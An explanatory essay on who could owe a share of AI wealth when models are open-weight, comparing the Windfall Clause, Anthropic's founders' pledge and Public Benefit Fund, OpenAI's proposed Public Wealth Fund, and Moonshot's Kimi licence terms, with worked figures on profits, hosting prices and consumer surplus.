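# Who Owes a Share of AI Wealth When No One Owns the AI

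## What a sharing pledge assumes about ownership

A sharing pledge is a promise to give away part of the wealth gained from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made before anyone knows how large that wealth will be. Pledging early matters because people are more willing to promise away a fortune while it is still unlikely. Companies make such pledges, as do founders, who pledge their own shares. They are responding to the worry that AI could enrich a few firms while lowering wages or removing jobs elsewhere.

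Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, a pledge worth about $112 billion at the offering price, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The pledge depends on there being a company, named people who own large parts of it, and a stock exchange that puts a price on what they own.

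Advanced AI need not have a single owner. Anyone can already download capable models for free and alter them, and groups with no common owner can pool their computers to train new ones. If much of the wealth from AI comes from models like these, it is unclear who would owe a share, what it would be a share of, and whether anyone could collect it without a tax.

### How models reach their users

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare. Running the finished model is called inference. Companies measure and price inference in tokens, small units of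 text about the size of a short word.

Who can earn from a model depends largely on whether its developer publishes the weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access. Other developers release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, which anyone may download, run and change. Most of these developers withhold the training data and code, and some restrict use through their licences, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source".

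Once the weights are public, other businesses, called hosts, can run the model on their own machines and sell access, often in competition with the developer. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own work or products, can buy access from a host or run the model on its own machines, which is called self-hosting. Hosts and deployers can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical uses.

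Decentralized training changes an earlier stage. One model is trained on computers that are in many places and have different owners. Training a model across several data centers does not count as decentralized if one company owns them all.

### What has to be in place before a pledge pays

For a promise of this kind to end in a payment, four things have to be in place:

1. a party that is bound to pay;
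2. a gain that someone can measure in that party's hands;
3. a person or body entitled to claim the money;
4. a means of enforcement if the party refuses.

The same four questions apply to a tax or a levy. On paper, the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms contract in advance to donate part of any extreme profits, answers all four: a signatory owes a share of its annual profits to a "distributor", the other party to the contract, and the courts enforce the debt. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that court enforcement is weak. Only a firm of enormous wealth and power could ever owe large sums under the clause, and such a firm might win in court or find a loophole.

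The Anthropic founders' pledge meets most of the first half of the list but little of the second. The identities of the seven founders and the price of their shares are public. But the company's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients, so nobody has a claim to enforce. Anthropic has gone further with its Public Benefit Fund, into which it has already moved 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23. Canelakes notes, however, that the company wholly owns the fund and has announced no timetable for distributing the money.

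The size of the gain depends on how it is measured, even for a single company with published accounts. Under standard US accounting rules, Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Tully found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that without that charge and several others, including pay in stock, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in the same half-year. In November the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A pledge of profits would have yielded little or nothing that half-year, while a pledge of shares was worth tens of billions of dollars.

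A bound party is an identifiable person, company or state that owes a share, and the duty can rest on a promise, on law or on a moral argument. A promise binds only whoever made it, and often only morally. In the Giving Pledge, for example, very rich people commit most of their wealth to charity, and the pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe this as a moral commitment, not a legal one. If a promise takes the form of a contract, courts can enforce it. Law can also bind people who promised nothing, as it does with taxes. Moral arguments can apply to such people too, for instance on the ground that AI companies profit from centuries of other people's writing, but these arguments are not enforceable on their own.

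A shorter 2019 paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, also called *The Windfall Clause*, granted that taxation might be preferable to a pledge overall. Its case for the pledge was partly practical, since a pledge needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority. That is an advantage as long as only a few firms are worth persuading. The 2020 report leaned towards expecting this, because features of AI could leave one or a few firms dominant, though it added that economists were far from agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models AI development as a race, assumes there will be a winner. It represents the pledge as a number τ between 0 and 1, the share of the prize that "the winning firm" donates. The payout is τ times the prize, so there is no payout unless a firm wins the prize.

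### Three ways the owner can go missing

In the mildest case, the developer is known, and may even have signed a pledge, but gives the model away. Much of the gain then goes to other people, and the developer cannot undo the release, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a firm that tries to escape its pledge by selling its AI to a firm that never signed. They argued that this would fail because the sale price counts as profit, which the first firm would have to share. That argument does not apply to a free download, which has no sale price. The developer may still earn something by hosting its own model, and a pledge could cover those earnings.

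It is harder to say who owes a share when the developer is one of many who changed the model. Suppose one company publishes the weights, a second fine-tunes them on legal documents, and a third adapts the result to Brazilian contracts and sells a drafting service that earns $100 in profit. The service would earn nothing without the original weights and, let us assume, nothing without the Brazilian adaptation. If we judge each company by what would be lost without it, the first and third are each responsible for the whole $100, and the second may be too. Somebody therefore has to set a convention for dividing the profit, and each company can argue that the others should owe the share. Bengio and colleagues call it unclear who should be held accountable when an open-weight model is modified for harmful purposes. A rule for sharing profit would have to assign responsibility along the same chain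 of developers.

Finally, a model may have no single developer. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, was an early step in this direction. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues describe in *Democratising AI* (2023). The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government paid for it, so BLOOM was not quite ownerless and there was still someone to contact. Decentralized training could in principle happen without a coordinator or a funder. A pledge would then bind no one from the start, even if hosts and deployers later made a great deal of money from the model.

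### Where a dollar of AI value ends up

If no one owns an AI, the money it makes can still end up in at least six places, and it is much more visible in some than in others.

| Who receives it | How it arrives | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fees for access, a higher share price | Company accounts, founders' wealth |
| Host | The margin on selling inference | Company accounts |
| Chip maker | Sales of hardware | Company accounts |
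| Deployer | Lower costs, better products | Company accounts, mixed with all its other income |
| Worker | Higher pay, or the same pay for fewer hours | Pay records, except for the free time |
| Customer | Lower prices, or services once out of reach | No company's profits |

Anthropic, a closed developer, had revenue of $16.3 billion and computing costs of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Computing therefore took about 55 cents of each dollar customers paid. Adjusted operating profit was about 10 cents, leaving roughly 35 cents for cash wages and everything else. The computing share is falling, and was 48 cents in the second quarter alone.

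Much of the money spent on computing ultimately goes to equipment makers. According to Tully, chips and other gear account for around 80% of a data center's cost. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, made $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit was 56% of its revenue and about forty times Anthropic's adjusted profit for two quarters. Not all of Anthropic's equipment spending goes to Nvidia, since it also has contracts for Google's chips. A pledge limited to companies that train models would not cover the profits of equipment makers.

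When the model is open-weight, there is less revenue to share. By an estimate Downing cites, Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, on serving customers, and most of the rest on research and development. A host that runs somebody else's published model doesn't have to pay for that research, and competition between hosts can push the price down towards the cost of inference. Hosts with other models and hardware will have different costs, so the 18 cents is only a rough indication of how far prices might fall. The deployer can keep the savings as profit or pass them on to its workers or customers.

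The customers' part is the hardest to see. Economists call it consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what the buyer pays. Suppose a translation agency has one customer, who would pay up to $100 for a document and pays $80. The surplus is $20. The agency pays a translator $70 and keeps $10. Then the agency switches to an open-weight model, which costs it $1 per document, and rivals with the same model force the price down to $6. The customer's surplus rises to $94. A second customer, who would pay no more than $30 and used to go without, now buys a translation and gains $24.

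The agency makes $5 on each of two documents, so its profit is still $10. Consumer surplus has risen from $20 to $118. The developer gave the model away and received nothing, so sharing 80% of its receipts would distribute nothing. The $98 that customers gained does not appear in the accounts of any company involved.

Not all of that $98 is new wealth. The first customer's $74 saving comes mostly out of the $70 the translator used to earn, so the net gain to society depends on what the translator can do with the time instead. The second customer's $24 gain took nothing from anyone. Counting only the surplus would record the translator's lost income as a gain, while counting only profits would record no change.

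Releasing a model for free is already a way of sharing, so one could argue that no pledge is needed. Seger and colleagues distinguish access to using and developing AI from a share in its profits. Publishing the weights gives people that access, and for the customer with the $30 translation it may be worth more than any donation. But people benefit in proportion to what they can do with a model or buy from those who have one, and publishing the weights does nothing specifically for the translator. The benefits also reach some countries much sooner than others. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the figure was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

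## The Windfall Clause and the share pledges of 2026

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give people money if it earned a great deal from AI. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but were unsure whether a company could lawfully sign such a promise, so in the summer of 2018 they asked an intern, Cullen O'Keefe, to find out. O'Keefe told this history on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), and didn't think the legal question was particularly hard.

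### What a signatory would owe

Any firm that builds or uses advanced AI could sign the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues treat annual profits of 1% or more of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies, as a windfall. They chose a percentage over a dollar figure because the world economy may be much larger by the time any firm earns that much, especially if AI speeds up growth. Profit here means the whole company's income before income tax.

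The amount owed rises in brackets, as with an income tax. The last column of this table shows where the brackets fall if world product is $120 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world product | Rate on that slice | Slice in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | First $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

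O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect that better ones exist. Besides raising money, the 1% bracket creates a record of small payments over the years, which will make it harder for a firm to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. It also gives the distributor some practice before the sums become huge. Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, a firm always keeps more by earning more.

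A signatory that made $6 trillion in profit in a year, or 5% of world product, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $960 billion on the remaining $4.8 trillion. The total would be about $970 billion, or 16% of its profits.

No company has come close to that. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found one firm with profits above the 0.1% line, the oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world product. Nvidia would now cross the line too. Four quarters like the one that ended in October 2026 would bring it $261 billion in profit, and as a signatory it would owe about $1.4 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing. It would have to earn nearly forty times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 just to reach the 1% bracket.

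O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the low odds of ever paying also make the clause lawful in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there may give away reasonable amounts of company money if they think the company benefits, for instance through goodwill. They argue that a court should judge even a gift of hundreds of billions of dollars by its expected cost on the day the company signs the clause. They compare the clause to stock options, which may be worth little when a company grants them and billions when an executive uses them.

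O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under their illustrative rates and their projection of world product for that year, the firm would owe $488 billion annually. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, those payments cost about $650 million today. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. The argument that signing costs little gets weaker once a firm can see the profits coming, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

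### The same profit spread over more firms

The brackets apply to each signatory separately, so the total depends heavily on how many firms share the profit. Here is the same $6 trillion divided equally among different numbers of signatories, with world product still at $120 trillion.

| Number of firms | Profit of each | Owed by each | Owed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 trillion | $971 billion | $971 billion |
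| 2 | $3 trillion | $371 billion | $742 billion |
| 5 | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $54 billion |
| 10 | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | $48 billion |
| 60 | $100 billion | $0 | $0 |

If five firms split the $6 trillion in profit equally, they owe only a small part of what a single firm would, because none of them earns enough to reach the 20% bracket. If sixty firms split it, each earns about 0.08% of world product and owes nothing, even though all sixty have signed. The firms also owe nothing if competition lowers prices until customers receive the whole $6 trillion, because the firms then have no extra profit.

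O'Keefe and colleagues considered that a parent company might spread its profits among subsidiaries to keep each one under the threshold, so they suggest that the contract count the combined profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries. That works against a single owner, but not for sixty independent companies with no common parent.

A defender of the clause could reply that it was never meant for this case. O'Keefe and colleagues say their main motive is the danger that shareholders of one or a few firms could gain unprecedented wealth and political power. Sixty competing firms pose less of that danger, and customers who get AI at cost pose none. But they also wanted the money to support people who lose their work to automation, and a translator who has lost work to AI needs help just as much if sixty firms share the profits.

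If the threshold for the 1% rate were lowered to 0.01% of world product, or $12 billion, each of the sixty firms would owe $880 million, and together they would owe about $53 billion. But a company can earn $12 billion a year without any breakthrough in AI. The high threshold is meant to separate an AI windfall from ordinary business success, and even at 0.1% it does so imperfectly, since Saudi Aramco's profits came from oil. With a much lower threshold, the clause would resemble a second corporate income tax that companies could decline to pay by not signing.

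The example also assumes that everyone signs. A firm that signs must compete for investors with firms that haven't, and investors may prefer a company that can keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They tentatively suggest letting the firm pay the distributor in shares and sell new investors a class of shares with a better claim on the windfall than the distributor's. The firm could then raise money on much the same terms as its rivals. The clause still wouldn't cover the rivals' profits, though, and [free models can increase the number of rivals] considerably.

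### Who would take the signatory to court

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors: a fund in which experts choose projects that improve welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that pays for uses of AI that advance the United Nations' development goals. Any of them could sue a firm that refused to pay. The contract would probably be binding, because American courts generally enforce promises to charity that others have relied on, and setting up a distributor would count as reliance. Under Delaware law, shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the contract, so a lawsuit filed when the windfall arrived would probably be too late.

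The contract might not survive a challenge from the signatory's own lawyers. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published a critique that Leike, an AI safety researcher, had written two years earlier. Leike imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. The people who draft the clause have to close every loophole long before then, on a budget of perhaps $10 million, a millionth of what the firm could spend.

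Leike looked for court cases as lopsided as this and found nothing close. When US states sued the big tobacco companies, the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. For a ratio of a million to one, the tobacco companies would have had to spend less than $8,000. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet. The campaigners had no lawyers of their own and spent about £30,000 in ten years, while the company reportedly spent several million dollars. Even that ratio is less than a thousand to one. Leike concluded that we have no evidence that the legal system would still work in the case of a windfall.

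Leike admitted to making up the numbers, and they are too high for the schedule above. If world product is $120 trillion, a firm that earned $11 trillion would owe about $1.97 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The ratio falls from a million to one to about 200,000 to one, which is still far higher than any in Leike's examples.

O'Keefe responded in the comments to a reader, Paolo Bova, who had asked who the firm's opponent would be and suggested that wealthy states might pay to keep the fight more even. O'Keefe agreed, and gave this as one reason for finding the critique not very convincing. O'Keefe thought the worst arrangement would be for a vast number of people to each have to sue for a small share, whereas one or a few recipients would have enough at stake to fight properly. O'Keefe also wanted the contract to make the developer pay its opponents'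 legal fees, and thought it best to turn the debt into a security, a financial asset that investors can hold and trade. The 2020 proposal had included the more unusual idea of giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

These answers do more to address the imbalance in the courtroom than the imbalance in drafting. A distributor with a claim to $2 trillion should be able to find backers, as Leike's critique also concedes in a footnote that credits the researcher Richard Ngo. But money raised after the windfall can't rewrite a contract from decades earlier, and the firm could use a real loophole however good the other side's lawyers were. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a supplement to a study of English law that its author shelved in 2023, raises the further concern that even if the distributor wins, the courts may have no satisfactory remedy for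 a developer's breach of the clause.

### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

A pledge of shares avoids some of this. The shares already exist, and their price is public once the company is listed. O'Keefe and colleagues considered several variants of this kind. In one, the payment would depend on the firm's market value, which is harder for managers to push down than profits because shareholders would object. In another, the firm would issue new shares to a nonprofit whenever its profits or market value passed a set level.

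Anthropic's seven cofounders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and they have pledged 80% of them, or about 1.35 billion. In late October, Sataua valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the share price from Anthropic's latest private funding round. At the $83 listing price on November 18, it was worth $112 billion. The higher share price alone had added more than $30 billion in under a month.

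None of this money has to reach charities soon. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, and their revocable pledges set no dates. They could meet the pledges by giving to a charity, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account for future donations. Donor-advised funds have no minimum annual payout, so shares could stay in one for years before a working charity received anything. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. But in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he also said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

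The founders could give away the shares and still keep control. The planned governance structure, as Sataua describes it, gives a company run by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder can stay in that company while keeping only 2% of the shares they held at the listing. The Windfall Clause has the same limit, since it would distribute AI profits but leave control of AI with the firm.

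Anthropic itself promised the Public Benefit Fund, announcing in October that it would commit 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, subject to stockholder approval. The fund is meant to support nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, and address problems such as AI's effect on workers.

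Anthropic owns its fund outright, as a limited liability company, which it says makes it easier to switch between forms of giving. This structure also gives outsiders little power over the money. A state attorney general can usually sue the managers of an American charity if they misuse its funds, though O'Keefe and colleagues think attorneys general have poor incentives to do so. They therefore suggest that a windfall fund's charter give a third party the right to monitor and sue the fund's managers. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern its fund, but has not named anyone with such a right.

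Anthropic also says that its board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, though the board can decide each time not to add anything. The baseline is reportedly the listing price, and Canelakes calculates that the first addition would then become possible at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, according to the announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). This includes the founders' pledge and a programme in which employees pledge shares and the company adds more. The founders' pledge is about 8% of the company, using the same share count that gives 5% for the fund. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts are worth $76 billion, or a little under 5% of the company. With the fund,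 the total is about 18%, so Anthropic's figure is roughly right. But nearly half of that 18% is the founders' pledge, which they can revoke.

### A donated stake in OpenAI

In a policy document in April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold shares in AI companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), companies would voluntarily donate a small stake to the US government, whereas a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the transfer compulsory. In June, President Trump spoke favourably of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies.

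The size of the stake was still unclear that month. Industry sources estimated it at between 1% and 5%, so the 5% people sometimes cite is the top of an estimate, not a commitment by OpenAI. Private investors then valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, which would have made a 1% stake worth about $8.5 billion and a 5% stake about $42.5 billion. Divided equally among some 340 million Americans, the stake would come to a single payment of between $25 and $125 each, or much smaller annual payments if the fund kept the shares and paid out only dividends.

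Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold shares in private companies, or would have to use an affiliated body. Nobody had settled who would run the fund, whether it would vote its shares, or how the money would reach households. OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to join, and a person close to Anthropic said the company was not in talks with the administration about donating shares.

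The plan's fund is also only for American citizens, so it would send nothing to a translator in Brazil, even if OpenAI's model had taken over the translator's work. O'Keefe and colleagues saw worldwide distribution as one of the main advantages of their clause, because the companies most likely to earn a windfall are in countries that are already rich.

### What happens to the pledges when AI gets cheap

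A share is a claim on one company's future profits, so the value of a pledge of shares depends on how much profit investors expect that company to make. Price competition can reduce that value quickly. For example, an AI company might have $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. If competition from free models forces it to cut prices by 10% and it sells the same amount, its revenue falls to $90 while its costs stay at $80, so its profit falls from $20 to $10. If investors keep paying the same multiple of profits, the share price also halves.

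Here is what the two Anthropic pledges would be worth at the listing price, at half that price, and at the price that may allow the board to add shares.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $35.1 billion | $56 billion |
| $83 | $70.3 billion | $112 billion |
| $124.50 | $105.4 billion, or about $148 billion if the board adds 2% | $168 billion |

If the share price fell by half because open models had cut Anthropic's margins, the fund would lose $35.1 billion. The world would not be poorer by that amount, since customers would be paying less. But cheaper AI also gives employers more reason to replace workers, so the fund could be smallest when the most people had lost their jobs and needed the money.

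The 2% additions make the fund depend even more on Anthropic's success. A 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value, while a 50% fall would halve it. This design is sensible if the worry is that one company will capture most of the wealth from AI, because the public's stake grows with the company. The design gives no protection if the wealth goes elsewhere.

A pledge of shares still works better than the Windfall Clause when AI companies face competition. At half the listing price, the fund would have $35 billion to give away, while Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause at that price or the full one. The fund could also sell its shares early and buy shares in a broad mix of companies, including chip makers, hosting companies and businesses that use AI. It would then benefit from AI profits wherever listed companies made them, but not from what customers gained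 through lower prices.

### The four conditions, applied to each promise

Set against the four conditions for a payment, the promises fall short in different places.

| | Windfall Clause | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund | Public Wealth Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any firm that signs | Seven founders, morally | Anthropic, for shares already in the fund | Nobody yet |
| What gain | Profit above 0.1% of world product | Market value of their shares | Market value of its shares | Value of whatever stake companies donate |
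| Who can claim | The distributor | Nobody named | Nobody named | Citizens, if the final terms say so |
| Means of enforcement | Suing for breach of contract | None | None from outside the company | None yet |

Of the four, only the Windfall Clause has a claimant who could go to court, but it covers a level of profit that few companies have ever reached. The gain covered by the two Anthropic pledges already exists, though no outsider has a right to it.

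Anthropic and its founders could fix this without any new law by irrevocably transferring the shares to an independent trust, with named beneficiaries and someone entitled to sue the trustees. Leike's objection would then lose much of its force, because the trust would already own the shares and would not have to sue a far richer opponent to collect a debt. The founders could no longer change their minds, and the company could no longer choose between forms of giving.

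Even a perfect trust of this kind would at first hold only Anthropic shares. A hosting company that makes money running someone else's free model has promised nothing, and neither has a law firm that cuts its costs by running one on its own machines. Each would have to volunteer a share, and a company with thin margins and many competitors has less to gain from a reputation for generosity than a famous AI developer does.

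## Kimi and the money made from freely downloadable models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models and lets anyone download them. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company began selling access to its most capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. It published them on time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time.

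K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models at its launch. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Willison noted that no open-weight model had done so well against frontier models before. Moonshot is easy to identify, so it could sign a pledge. But a pledge can only cover what Moonshot itself gains from Kimi, and much of the money goes to others.

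### What Moonshot earns

Moonshot sells subscriptions to Kimi and charges by the token. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, reached $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026 was $32.6 billion, about a hundred times Moonshot's June figure. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, reportedly took in 475 million yuan, or roughly $70 million, in the first seven months of the year.

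Investors expect far more. *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion after the release of Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot then filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing and sought new money at a valuation of $50 billion. If it put 5% of its shares into a fund like Anthropic's at that valuation, the fund would hold $2.5 billion in shares, compared with $70.3 billion in Anthropic's fund at the listing price.

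Moonshot is the only seller of a new model for less than two weeks. It began selling K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, and K3.1 Pro followed a similar schedule. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot gives up its monopoly so quickly partly because its first model, which was closed, attracted little interest, whereas its open models made the company known abroad. Moonshot also doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone who wants Kimi, and had to pause new sign-ups after the K3 launch. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the remaining customers.

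### Where the rest of the money goes

More than ten companies sell access to K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some are only resellers, which pass requests on to whoever runs the model. Others, such as Together AI and DigitalOcean, host the model themselves and pay for the computing.

The table shows what a customer would pay for a job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 tokens of output. The K3 prices come from Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The prices for the older Kimi K2.5 come from two less established sites, AIGazine and apiyis.

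| Model and seller | Price of the job |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 from the host DeepInfra | $0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot and most hosts | $6.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $4.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic | $8.00 |

The comparison is rough because different models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. DeepInfra undercut Moonshot by 25% on K2.5, as one would expect when rivals can all sell the same free model. On K3, most hosts charged the same as Moonshot, even though their hardware costs differ. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price. High demand just after the launch could explain the matching prices, and so could a new licence that lets Moonshot claim part of the larger hosts' revenue.

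Chip makers such as Nvidia earn money whichever host the customer chooses. Huawei has also announced that its Ascend 950 systems can run K3.1 Pro. Neither company needs an agreement with Moonshot to profit from a larger supply of free models.

Some deployers earn a great deal too. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Cursor had obtained the model through the host Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. By then Cursor had reportedly passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, more than three times Moonshot's figure for June. Most of that revenue predates Composer 2, so Cursor doesn't owe its success to Kimi. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the computing for the final model came from the Kimi base, according to Digital Applied (2026). Dividing Composer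 2's profit by share of computing would therefore give Moonshot about a quarter, but dividing it by what each company could have earned alone would give a different result.

### How much customers save

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue tried to measure what open models are worth to the people who buy AI. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models performed about 90% as well as closed models on release, soon narrowed the gap, and cost 87% less to run. Yet closed models still processed nearly 80% of the tokens.

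Nagle and Yue then estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if customers stopped using closed models wherever a better and cheaper open one was available. Across the whole market, the switch would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. That figure is projected from one marketplace and depends on the benchmarks measuring what buyers care about. Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) describes the money as value that organizations forgo when they overlook open models. A company might have good reasons to stay with a closed model, such as the cost of switching or a need for reliability that no benchmark measures.

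Buyers on OpenRouter seem to have shifted toward open-weight models since then. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that these models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot of usage there. He counted only tokens from models that could be identified as open or closed, so his figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. In addition, OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, unlike a bank with a long contract.

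Open models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens because they are cheaper. If they cost 87% less per token, a 20% share of tokens is about 3% of what customers spend, and a 69% share is about 23%. The share of spending in 2026 is probably higher, because the best open models are no longer so cheap. K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, while an 87% discount would make it about an eighth. A rule that takes a percentage of revenue would still miss much of the benefit from open models, since most of that benefit is money customers save.

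### A licence that already collects

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives it a way to claim part of what hosts earn from the model. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell K3 for free, with two main exceptions. The first covers "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to the model with real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. The second requires very large products to display the name "Kimi K3".

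| Who uses K3 | Duty under the licence |
|---|---|
| A company whose staff use it internally | None |
| A small translation agency that sells documents translated with it | None |
| An app that includes it and earns over $20 million a month | Display "Kimi K3" |
| A host whose group earns $15 million a year | None |
| A host whose group earns $50 million a year | Agree terms with Moonshot |

The $20 million threshold applies to a group's total revenue, so Amazon would exceed it even if it made only a dollar from K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Exceeding it only obliges the host to negotiate and does not trigger a fixed royalty.

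In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3 services, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*. The talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies, and Chinasoft, a Chinese IT company, had announced one in July. At the full 30%, Moonshot would receive $1.80 of the $6 charged for the job in the price table, and the host would keep $4.20 for computing, staff and profit.

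Earlier licences required much less. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 had only the display rule, for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classes it as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a company to request permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. That rule targeted a handful of Meta's largest rivals, and a company that passed 700 million users later would not need permission. K3's licence is based on revenue over any 12 months, so hosts can come under its terms as they grow.

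### Adding a public share to the licence

A developer could write a similar clause for the public's benefit. It might require every host above the threshold to pay 5% of its revenue from the model to an independent charity, and give the charity the right to sue. In theory, this would meet all four conditions for a payment. The clause would bind the hosts, their sales would be the gain, the charity would be the claimant, and the courts could enforce the debt. It would also apply to companies that had never volunteered a share.

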